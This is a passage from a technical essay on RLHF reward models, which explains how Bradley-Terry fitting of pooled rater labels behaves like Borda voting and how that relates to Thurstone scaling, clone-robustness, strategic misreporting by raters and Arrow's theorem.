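Thurstone warned of this difficulty when he extended his method from one observer to a group. He thought the extension was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of a specimen. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences about length and formatting account for much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and these preferences fit Thurstone's description.

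Unequal noise in raters' choices distorts the fitted distances even when the raters have the same values. Suppose a careful rater and a hurried rater both value A over B by 1 on a shared scale. The careful rater picks A with probability $\sigma(3)=0.95$, and the hurried rater with probability $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$. Reward models fitted separately to each rater would give gaps of 3 and 0.5, as if the careful rater cared six times as much. Pooling equal numbers of their labels gives A a win share of 0.79 and a fitted gap of 1.31, whereas the true gap is 1 and the average of the two separate fits is 1.75.

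The pooled gaps also don't grow in proportion to the true ones. If the true gap doubled to 2, the raters would pick A with probabilities of 0.998 and 0.73, and the pooled gap would be 1.85, an increase of only about 40%.

Even the order can be wrong if the raters judge different pairs. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and C is better than B by 2. If the careful rater compares A with B and the hurried one compares C with B, the fitted gap over B is 3 for A and 1 for C. The reward model then ranks A above C, although both raters value C more.

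Noise can also vary from one response to another. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens, each harder to judge than the one before. The second beats the first 71% of the time, and the third beats the second just as often, but the distance between the second and third is 50% larger than the distance between the first and second. He concluded that equal win rates mean equal distances only if the specimens are equally ambiguous, and he doubted that this would hold for English compositions. Model responses are also compositions, and they cover a far wider range of subjects.

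The choice of the logistic curve matters less for win shares in the middle of the range than for those at the ends. The table compares the logistic curve with Thurstone's normal curve, rescaled so that the two agree at a win share of 0.9.

| Win share | Gap with a logistic curve | Gap with a normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.99 |
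| 0.999 | 6.91 | 5.30 |

Thurstone thought that experiments could determine the curve's shape, because only the right curve would give consistent distances across many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton say the logistic curve is popular because it fits the data better and is mathematically convenient. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that the money values raters place on improvements cluster more tightly than a logistic curve would predict. This is weak evidence against the logistic curve, because Bradley-Terry restricts the errors around a given gap, not how gaps vary across pairs.

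### Pairs that one response always wins

Whitfill and Slocum make a stronger objection by imagining two comparisons. In the first, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both cases, so Bradley-Terry gives both pairs about the same gap in score. This problem would arise even if one person supplied all the labels.

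Davidson and Marschak described this problem in 1958. Everyone prefers six cents to five, and everyone prefers $5,000 to nothing, so if equal choice frequencies meant equal differences in value, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000. They called this "intuitively absurd" and limited their theory to choices that sometimes go either way. They thought that extending it to other choices might not be trivial. Developers of reward models don't apply this limit and also train on pairs where the choice always goes the same way.

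Bradley-Terry could still tell the two corrections apart if their win shares differed slightly. If the spelling fix won 99% of the time and the medical correction 99.99%, the score gaps would be 4.60 and 9.21. But measuring that difference would take thousands of labels for each kind of pair, and the rare losses would probably come from slips of attention. If raters click the wrong response once in a hundred comparisons whatever the stakes, neither share can exceed 99%.

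The objection is a case of unequal noise. A spelling error makes little difference to a response's value, but it is so easy to see that raters' judgements of it have almost no noise. Two medical answers may differ enormously in their consequences and still split raters evenly if only a doctor could tell which is right. A win share measures how reliably raters pick one response over the other, which reflects importance only if more important differences are also easier to see.

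When all raters prefer the same response, its win share is 1 and the log-odds are infinite, so no finite gap between the scores fits the data exactly. The loss for such a pair is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart, though less and less strongly. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends, or because the network can't widen it without fitting other pairs worse. The final gap therefore depends on the length of training and the flexibility of the network as well as on the raters.

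This affects whole datasets. After filtering, every training pair in HelpSteer3 is unanimous, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would push the scores of every pair apart without limit. Raheja and Pochhi describe the same weakness in Direct Preference Optimization, which tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic. A variant called Identity Preference Optimization stops the gaps from growing by replacing the logistic loss with a squared one, which pulls every gap towards a target the designers chose in advance.

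Large gaps are hard to estimate even when raters are not quite unanimous. Raising a win share from 0.5 to 0.505 widens the gap by 0.02, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 widens the gap by 0.70. Sun, Shen and Ton therefore advise comparing responses that are fairly close in value. This advice is in tension with their proposal to compare responses across prompts, because such pairs have wider gaps, which are harder to measure.

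### One label per pair

Most pairs in preference data have only one label, so the data don't show how often either response would win. Taken alone, each label is a win share of 1 or 0, which implies an infinite gap between the two responses' scores. Whitfill and Slocum also object to Bradley-Terry on this ground, since one choice can't show how often a rater would make it again.

The usual ways of estimating the scores need far more data than is available for reward modeling. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous language models, had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons in the version that Sun, Shen and Ton discuss. Each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. A reward model may be trained on only half as many comparisons as responses, and it must also score responses that were never compared.

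To rate a sports team that hasn't played yet, statisticians predict its strength from features such as its composition or funding, using a formula fitted to other teams' results. A reward model does the same with text. It turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and computes the score from that. Responses with similar embeddings get similar scores, so the network can learn how often raters prefer one response to another from many similar pairs.

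In the previous section's example, 1,000 pairs of brief and long answers have one label each, and 600 of the labels favour the brief answer. A network that could detect only length would score every brief answer 0.41 higher than the long one, even in pairs on which all raters would have agreed, because it can't distinguish those pairs from the others. A network that memorised every pair would treat each label as a unanimous result and drive all the gaps towards infinity. Useful distances come from a network between these extremes, and they depend on which pairs it treats as alike.

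Sun, Shen and Ton prove that this borrowing can work. As the number of comparisons grows, the network's estimated gaps approach the true ones over most of the range of embeddings. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, and that few comparisons have win shares close to 0 or 1. Under these assumptions, sparse labels alone don't prevent accurate estimates, but the proof doesn't cover raters with different rewards or different amounts of noise.

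### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton also argue that developers may not need accurate distances. If the aim is to find the best response, a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. They call this order consistency. For any two prompt-response pairs with true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and estimated rewards $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$, it requires

$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0.$$

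The estimated gap in reward between any two responses must have the same sign as the true gap. Equivalently, the estimated reward must be an increasing function of the true reward, though it can stretch or shrink the distances. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward will then always keep the best of them.

This approach needs a weaker assumption about raters. They must be more likely to choose correctly as the true gap grows, but the probability doesn't have to follow a logistic curve. The paper shows that a model that predicts the noisy labels well enough will also get most of the true order right. The guarantee requires the model to match more than 85% of the labels, but the InstructGPT contractors disagreed so often that no model could match more than about 84% of theirs.

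If the scores don't need to represent distances, a simpler method is possible. Sun, Shen and Ton split up the pairs, label each chosen response a win and each rejected one a loss, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. They use the predicted log-odds of winning as the score. Because the classifier's input doesn't include the other response in the pair, the method suits data in which responses are paired more or less at random. It would overrate responses that were mostly compared with weak ones.

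The team compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and two public datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used an existing reward model to simulate the raters, treating its scores as true and adding errors so that between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong. They then had each trained model pick the best of 500 responses and measured how much the pick improved the true score. Classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

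The simulated raters shared one reward and one noise scale, and their errors followed a logistic curve, so the data met the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions. The model still did worse than the other method in most of these comparisons, which supports the claim that developers don't need it for picking a response. The experiments can't show how well either method handles raters with different preferences, and with such raters it isn't clear which order is correct.

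### When distances still matter

Picking the best of 500 responses depends only on the order of their scores, but when developers use the scores to train a policy, the gaps between them also matter. Suppose the reference model writes three responses equally often and $\beta$ is 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the trained policy writes the best one 67% of the time. With scores of 0, 1 and 5, which give the same order, it writes the best one 98% of the time.

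Distances also matter when a policy improves on some prompts at the expense of others. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a dangerous medical answer, an improvement worth 100, while another improves two other answers by 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far better overall. Such trade-offs occur in training. When the researchers tracked 100 held-out examples through a run of Direct Preference Optimization, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. Averaging Bradley-Terry scores gives extra weight to prompts on which raters choose consistently, whether or not those prompts are important.

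Risky choices depend on distances for a similar reason. A policy whose responses vary is a kind of gamble for the user. Suppose one policy always gives a middling answer B, while another gives an excellent answer A half the time and a poor answer C the other half. The second policy is better if the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, and we can't tell that from their order alone. Baccelli and Mongin explain how economists reverse this reasoning to infer utility differences from people's choices between gambles.

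The distances implied by people's choices between gambles need not match those that Bradley-Terry infers from how inconsistently people choose. Davidson and Marschak give a condition for the two to agree. When a person chooses between pairs of options drawn from A, C and a gamble with an even chance of either, she must pick A over the gamble exactly as often as she picks the gamble over C. If she picks A over the gamble more often than that, the gamble lies closer to C than to A on the scale inferred from choice frequencies, and the average of A's and C's scores overstates the gamble's value to her.

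## The voting rule inside a pooled reward model

No set of scores can reproduce the win shares in the sleep example, because the five raters don't share a reward. Training still returns the scores that best fit the labels. If each response to a prompt has its own free score, and raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by the Borda rule, a known voting method.

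Under the Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, so three ranked options get 2, 1 and 0 points. The option with the most points wins. Each point is a win in a pairwise comparison, so labels on pairs are enough to apply the rule. A response's Borda score is its points divided by the most it could have received, which equals its average win share against the other responses.

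### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Take $m$ responses to one prompt. Let $p_{ij}$ be the win share of response $i$ over response $j$, and $r_i$ the score of response $i$. With equally many labels for every pair, the logistic loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\,\log\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

Changing one score $r_i$ affects only the pairs that include response $i$. The derivative of the loss with respect to that score is

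$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j\neq i}\big[\sigma(r_i-r_j)-p_{ij}\big],$$

the sum of the differences between predicted and actual win shares. At the minimum the derivative is zero for every response, so the fitted scores $\hat r$ satisfy

$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j) \;=\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij} \;=\; B_i,$$

where $B_i$ is the Borda score of response $i$. The model may get every single pair wrong, but each response's predicted average win share equals its actual one.

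It remains to show that a higher average goes with a higher score. Define

$$f(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sigma(t-\hat r_j).$$

This sum runs over all responses, including response $i$, which adds $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ when $t=\hat r_i$. Therefore $f(\hat r_i)=\tfrac12+(m-1)B_i$. The function $f$ is the same for every response and is increasing because $\sigma$ is, so $\hat r_i>\hat r_k$ exactly when $B_i>B_k$.

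This proof requires the logistic curve. With Thurstone's normal curve, the derivative would weight each difference by a factor that depends on the gap between the scores, so the averages would no longer have to match and the order could differ from Borda's.

The proof also assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores, which fails if, for example, one response wins all its comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) avoids the problem by adding a small penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$, which keeps the scores from growing without limit. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that a response's actual average win share then equals the predicted one plus $\lambda$ times its score. Both terms increase with the score, so ranking responses by score still gives the same order as ranking them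 by average win share.

### From chess ratings to RLHF

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the averages to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating the players in a tournament. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, and Lester Ford did so in 1957. All of them assumed that the contestants had real strengths and that the results followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so they used the equation to calculate those strengths.

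Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with a statement of the theorem close to the modern one. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied it to RLHF. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion she had in mind. Pooled training has to average over hidden context, and the theorem shows what kind of average results.

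Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) had already tried to change the rule. They adjusted the votes so that the result would respect majorities, then used Zermelo's ratings to turn the adjusted votes into a mixture of options. The usual RLHF pipeline does not adjust raters' comparisons in this way.

### Fitted scores for the five raters

Three of the raters rank the brief answer A first, the thorough answer B second and B's clumsier version C third. The other two rank B first, C second and A third. A receives 6 of a possible 10 points, B 7 and C 2, so their average win shares are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. With C's score set to zero, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of about 1.24 and B about 1.55.

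| Comparison | Actual win share | Predicted win share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The model ranks B first and predicts that most raters would choose it over A, although three of the five raters prefer A to both B and C. This happens because the model has to score all three responses on one scale, where B's unanimous win over C raises its score and A's narrow win over C keeps A's score lower. More labels wouldn't help, because the theorem describes the fit to unlimited data.

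Suppose the reference model writes the three answers equally often. With $\beta=1$, the trained policy writes B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With $\beta=0.1$, it writes B about 95% of the time and A almost all the rest. A majority of raters would then nearly always get an answer they like less than another the model could have written.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same pattern of rankings, with colours in place of answers, to argue that RLHF should drop the Borda rule. They point out that the majority's favourite wins when there are only two colours, and that adding a third reverses the result even though everyone still ranks the first two the same way. In the sleep example, A leads B by 0.41 when raters see only those two answers, but B leads A by 0.31 when the clumsy answer C is added.

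### How the choice of pairs decides the winner

The result also depends on how often raters see each pair. Suppose they compare A with B $w$ times as often as they compare A with C or B with C. If A and B tie at a score $t$ above C, setting the derivatives for A and B to zero gives

$$\sigma(t)=0.6+0.1w \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma(t)=1-0.1w.$$

Both equations hold only when $w=2$, so A and B tie, at about 1.39 each, when raters compare them exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs. Above that ratio, A wins. At three times as often, A scores about 1.45 and B about 1.33. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that unequal numbers of comparisons were also needed in the first proof that the fit can overrule majorities, by Noothigattu and colleagues (2020).

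Developers usually sample responses from a language model and pair them up rather than setting these ratios by hand, so raters see common kinds of response more often. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for this case. They define a response's Borda score as its average win share against an opponent drawn from the same source as the candidates, counting a comparison between two responses of the same kind as half a win.

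Under this version of the theorem, B comes first for the five raters if C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates, and A comes first if C makes up less. The ranking of two good answers therefore depends on how often the language model writes a clumsy one, and it could change from one round of training to the next. In the calculation above with $\beta=1$, the trained policy writes C only 11% of the time, so if the developers sampled new candidates from that policy and had the same raters compare them, A would come first.

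The tournament method described earlier would have a similar effect. It would soon stop collecting comparisons between B and C, since all raters agree on which is better. If raters compared B with C less than a third as often as each of the other two pairs, A would win, and the developers' attempt to save labels would have changed the result of the vote.

### What the Borda rule rewards

A response's Borda score is the sum, across raters, of the fraction of the other responses that each rater ranks below it. A response does well if most raters place it fairly high, even if few place it first. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support.

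This is a reasonable aim for a model that must give everyone the same answer. The rule also gives some protection against unpopular results, because a response that loses a majority vote to each of the others can't come first. Its average win share is below 0.5, while the average over all responses is exactly 0.5. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner can't come last.

The objection is that the rule tends to reward blandness. Suppose a model writes four wedding toasts, one witty, one sentimental, one safe and one dull. Half of the raters rank them witty, safe, dull, sentimental, and the other half rank them sentimental, safe, dull, witty. The safe toast wins with an average win share of 0.67, although it is no rater's first choice. The witty and sentimental toasts each get 0.5, and the dull one gets 0.33. That may be the right outcome if all users must get the same toast, but a language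 model can write a different one for each user.

In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues show how the rule treats options that some people value highly and others don't value at all. Their options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is always worth its own number, while an option of 0.8 or more is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a coin flip hidden from the reward model. On average, every option is worth its own number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than these averages. The top option, worth 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise, has the same Borda score as an option that is always worth 0.45. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this as simply a defect, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

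They also examined reward models trained on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The rate was 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels, 3.7% for the one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the one trained on both. A user of the pooled model would probably not consider this a good compromise between the two criteria. But many ways of averaging would give an intermediate rate, so the experiment is better evidence that pooling can do harm than that it follows the Borda rule in particular.

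The strongest defence of the Borda rule comes from economics. Arrow's independence condition (see the next section) requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that this is too strict because it leaves no room for strength of preference. He would also let the group's ranking depend on how many other options each voter places between the two. Gendler (2024) explains in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* that this number carries some information beyond the order of the two options. Maskin proves that only the Borda rule meets his weaker condition together with several others that nearly all voting rules in use satisfy.

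In the sleep example, the two raters who like detail place C between B and A, so each gives B two points more than A. The three who like brevity place A directly above B, so each gives A one point more than B. These differences total four points in B's favor and three in A's. On Maskin's reading, the wider gap in the first group's rankings suggests that those two raters care more about this choice than the other three do.

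That inference is unreliable when a language model supplies the options. C sits between B and A only because the model happened to write a clumsier version of B. If it had written a clumsier version of A instead, the three raters who like brevity would have ranked it between A and B. A would then have won by 8 points to 4, even though the raters' preferences had not changed. Candidates in an election at least run for their own reasons, and voters' rankings of them may reflect how far apart their positions are, whereas the gaps in a rater's ranking of sampled responses depend on what the model tends to write.

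### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words, so a set of sampled responses may contain many near-duplicates. Under the Borda rule, these can change the scores of other responses.

Suppose the sleep example includes a second copy of C, and raters choose between the two copies at random. A's average win share is still 0.6, but B now always beats two opponents, so its average rises from 0.7 to 0.8. In the Bradley-Terry fit, B's lead over A grows from 0.31 to 0.76. Adding copies of A instead helps A. With three copies of A, one B and one C, A and B tie, and a fourth copy of A puts A ahead.

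This makes it possible to influence a reward model without changing any labels. Voting theorists have long studied how the Borda rule can be manipulated by adding options, and Lehtinen (2007) cites a 1998 paper by the philosopher Michael Dummett on the subject. In RLHF, someone who controls the candidate responses could favour one answer by adding many weaker ones that it beats. This can also happen by accident if the model that writes the candidates repeats one kind of answer.

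Procaccia and colleagues ask for a reward model that is robust to approximate clones, meaning responses that are very similar and that every rater values almost equally. Adding such a clone should change the existing scores very little, and the clone should score about the same as the original. They prove that the standard fit doesn't meet this requirement. Their alternative gives each response $y$ a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other candidate. The loss becomes

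$$-\sum_{y\neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where $P(y\succ y')$ is the win share of $y$ over $y'$. Two copies of an answer split the region that one copy had to itself, so together they count about as much as the original did alone. The fitted scores then match weighted average win shares, in which each opponent counts in proportion to its weight.

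The team tested the idea on a single prompt, using language models to write and rate the answers. They made two datasets, one with extra near-copies, and approximated both losses with neural networks. The near-copies changed the standard model's scores much more than the weighted model's. The test is small, with only one prompt and simulated raters, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

The proof requires win shares to change smoothly between similar responses, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. Halpern and colleagues note that the weights depend on the chosen embedding and measure of distance. For example, C has much the same content as B, so an embedding might place them close together, but every rater prefers B to C. C is therefore not a clone in the sense the proof requires, and weighting responses by uniqueness might not cancel its effect on A and B. Even if A had half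 the total weight and B and C had a quarter each, B would still come first.

### Why raters can gain by misreporting

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models inherit another property from the Borda rule: a rater can sometimes get a result she prefers by giving labels she doesn't believe. In the sleep example, a rater who likes brevity wants A to win, and B is its only serious rival. She thinks B is better than C, but if she marks C as better, she takes a point from B.

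If one rater does this, A and B tie at 6 points. If two do it, A wins with 6 points to B's 5. If all three do it, A still wins, but C comes second with 5 points and B last with 4. The reward model would then score C above B, although all five raters actually prefer B to C. A policy that kept some probability on each response would write C, the clumsy answer, more often than B, the good one.

Ordinary contractors have little reason to try this. They earn the same whichever answer wins, they may never see the rival responses again, and each supplies a small part of the labels. A quality check would also catch a rater who repeatedly contradicted the others on easy pairs such as B and C. The incentive matters more when raters care how the model behaves, for instance if a company trains on user feedback and an organised group wants to shift the model's answers on a political question. *Open Problems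 in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists strategic manipulation and incentive guarantees among the unsolved problems in this area.

Changing the voting rule wouldn't entirely remove the incentive to misreport. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule picks a single winner from rankings and at least three options can win, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, unless one voter always decides the outcome.

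### When pooled training follows the majority

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, even though its voting rule can overrule majorities, because each pair of responses usually has only one label. They assume that exactly one rater judges each pair, but they allow different raters to judge different pairs and a rater's labels to form a cycle. Every win share is then 0 or 1, so a response's average win share depends only on how many comparisons it won, and the Borda and Copeland rules give the same order. A response that wins all its comparisons scores highest, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the scores follow it.

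The assumption is realistic for data like InstructGPT's, and the filtered HelpSteer3 labels also have win shares of 0 or 1. But the "majority" in the theorem is just the one rater who happened to label the pair, so the result doesn't show that the reward model follows the majority of all raters.

Suppose a separately chosen random rater judges each of the three pairs in the sleep example. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, because it always beats C and beats A with probability 0.4. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. A, the response most raters prefer, is therefore less likely than B to come first, even though the conditions of the theorem hold every time. If one rater judged all three pairs, A would come first 60% of the time, which is the chance of picking a rater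 who likes brevity.

Another difficulty is that a reward model doesn't fit each prompt separately. Suppose the data contain thousands of prompts, each with a brief answer, a thorough one and a clumsy one, and the model gives all answers of the same kind the same score. Each pair has one label, but across prompts the brief answers beat the thorough ones 60% of the time, and the win shares are again 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The model then ranks thorough answers first, as the Borda theorem predicts. The same happens if each prompt has only two responses, as in MultiPref, as long as each pair of kinds is compared equally often. To keep the guarantee of Xiao and colleagues, the model would have to memorise the labels for each prompt, which would make it useless for scoring new responses.

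Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of tight labelling budgets. They also show that a reward model trained under their assumption can fail to reflect unanimous labels. If raters unanimously prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, all three responses get the same score. For data with several raters per pair, they recommend training on majority labels, which applies the Copeland rule described earlier.

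Strong stochastic transitivity, the condition from the previous section that limits how win shares can combine, gives a more robust guarantee that the Borda order and the majority order agree when pairs are sampled equally. Under this condition, a response that wins a majority against another also does at least as well as the loser against every third response, so its average win share is higher. All data that fit the Bradley-Terry model meet this condition, and so do many other datasets.

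The condition is plausible when responses differ mainly in quality and raters make occasional mistakes, since a better response should then do better against every alternative. It is less plausible when raters have lasting tastes in length or format, as the five raters do. Raters often disagree about length, so preference data probably violate the condition often.

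## Does Arrow's theorem apply to reward models?

In the sleep example, pooled training puts the thorough answer B above the brief answer A only because raters also compared both with a third answer, C. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining people's rankings must either let the order of two options depend on how people rank a third, or break one of a few other modest requirements. Writers on RLHF often cite his theorem as a limit on what a reward model can do. Others commonly reply that the theorem concerns rankings, while reward models work with numerical scores.

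### What Arrow proved

Arrow looked for a rule that takes a full ranking of the options from each person, with ties allowed, and returns one ranking for the group. The rankings show order but not strength of preference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow left strength out on purpose, because he saw no meaningful way to weigh one person's utility against another's. In their now standard form, his conditions are:

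- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings that people could have.
- Ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
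- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others want.

With at least two people and three options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting on each pair comes close but fails the ordering condition. If three raters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem covers rules that pick a single winner, or a set of acceptable options, so the problem remains even if a chatbot needs only the best response and not a full ranking. Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgements, so the theorem leaves open which one a group should give up.

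### Raters who share one reward

If all raters share one reward and differ only by random error, their labels are noisy measurements of that reward, and combining them is an estimation problem. The classic result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. If each person independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one person, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each rater picks the better response 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 raters would be right about 98% of the time.

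Arrow's theorem still applies to any rule developers might use here, but they no longer have a reason to want independence. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should then beat B about 86% of the time, even if no rater has compared them. A rule that met the independence condition could not use this evidence. If raters are measuring the same thing, comparing two responses through C is as reasonable as comparing the weights of two objects by weighing each against a third.

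The risks in this case come from bad measurement. The jury theorem fails if raters copy each other or share a bias. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who fall back on a default preference, such as for concise answers or familiar formats. Bradley-Terry scores can fit this preference perfectly, so the reward model learns it. The model then ranks a pair in the wrong order whenever the default preference outweighs the difference in value that raters notice, and more labels from the same raters wouldn't correct the error.

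### Raters who want different things

When raters differ in their values, the argument that reward models avoid Arrow's theorem by using cardinal information becomes important. Using more information than rankings contain is a recognised way around the theorem. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021), a paper on judging a student competition, notes that ratings can replace rankings and cites a 1976 proof by Keeney that averaging ratings meets all of Arrow's requirements.

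But unlike those ratings, a reward model's scores are the output of the rule rather than its input. Pooled training takes in choices, and the five raters' choices contain only their rankings. Training turns these rankings into win shares, and then into scores that put the responses in order. Because the procedure takes in rankings and returns a ranking, the theorem applies to it, even though it computes numbers in between.

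At least one condition must therefore fail. Suppose, as in the Borda theorem, that each response has its own free score and that raters compare every pair equally often. The scores always give a ranking, whatever the raters prefer. If every rater ranks A above B, then A beats B and everything that B beats, so A gets the higher score. All raters' labels count equally, so no rater is a dictator. Independence is the only remaining condition, so it must be the one that fails.

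To see it fail, let the two raters who put B first change their minds about C, moving it from second place to last:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters' ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Two raters' ranking | B, C, A | B, A, C |
| Average win share of A | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average win share of B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average win share of C | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| First place | B | A |

Three raters still prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, but A now comes first. Before the change, B led A by 0.31. C loses every comparison, so the fit needs a small penalty to keep the scores finite. As the penalty shrinks, A's lead over B approaches 0.41.

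Training on majority labels, which applies the Copeland rule, has the same weakness. In the original example, A wins both of its majority contests and comes first. If one of the three raters who like brevity moved C from last place to first, majorities would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and all three responses would tie, even though nobody had changed their ranking of A and B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all familiar voting methods that use people's rankings of three or more options violate independence.

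Some theorists conclude that the condition is too strong. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, presents the Borda rule as a way around the theorem because the rule meets Maskin's weaker condition, described in the previous section. Maskin's condition allows the result in the table above to change, since the two raters used to rank one response between B and A and now rank none there.

It is less clear how often such reversals happen in practice. *Better than Average* (2021) uses Bradley-Terry to rank language-processing systems, treating test items as voters. It notes that adding a third system can change the order of two others, but a search of its data found no such case with more than 10 test items. This is mildly reassuring, although reversals are less likely when systems differ in overall quality than when raters have opposed tastes.

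Arrow's theorem doesn't force pooled training to give up independence in the sleep example either. If the responses are arranged in a row in the order A, B, C, each rater has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it, both before and after the change in the table. Such preferences are called single-peaked. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that they can't produce majority cycles, and that with an odd number of voters the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Majority voting on each pair would therefore rank A first both times and meet the independence condition, which pooled training violates.

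*Beyond Arrow* (2026) considers the same way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result in model benchmarks, where metrics take the place of voters. For reward models, single-peaked preferences are plausible if raters disagree only about the ideal length of an answer, but less so if they also disagree about tone, formatting and caution.

### Two conditions with the same name

The phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" also refers to a property of Luce's choice rule, which underlies the Bradley-Terry model. Luce's condition concerns the probabilities with which options are chosen from different sets. For every set $S$ that contains both A and B, it requires

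$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(B\mid S)} = e^{\,r(A)-r(B)},$$

so the ratio doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and asks how the group's ranking responds when people's preferences change.

The sleep example shows how a model can meet Luce's condition but not Arrow's. Suppose the reference model writes all three answers equally often and $\beta=1$. With the fitted scores, the policy writes B about 1.36 times as often as A. If the developers block C after training, that ratio stays the same, as Luce's condition requires. If they remove C before the raters see it, the newly fitted scores lead the policy to write A 1.5 times as often as B. Luce's condition holds within each fitted model, but it does not limit how the scores change when the labels change. Bradley-Terry therefore satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives in Luce's sense, but this has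 no bearing on Arrow's theorem.

Luce's condition is also a factual claim about how people choose, and it can be false. The five raters choose A over B 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If a near-copy of A is added and the raters who like brevity pick between the copies at random, A gets 30% and B still gets 40%, so the ratio falls to 0.75 to 1.

Strictly speaking, removing C doesn't test Arrow's condition either, because it changes the set of options. Arrow helped to cause this confusion by illustrating his condition with a candidate who dies after the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over whether he had mixed up two requirements. Pooled training violates both, because adding C reverses the order of A and B, and so does a change in the raters' opinions of C.

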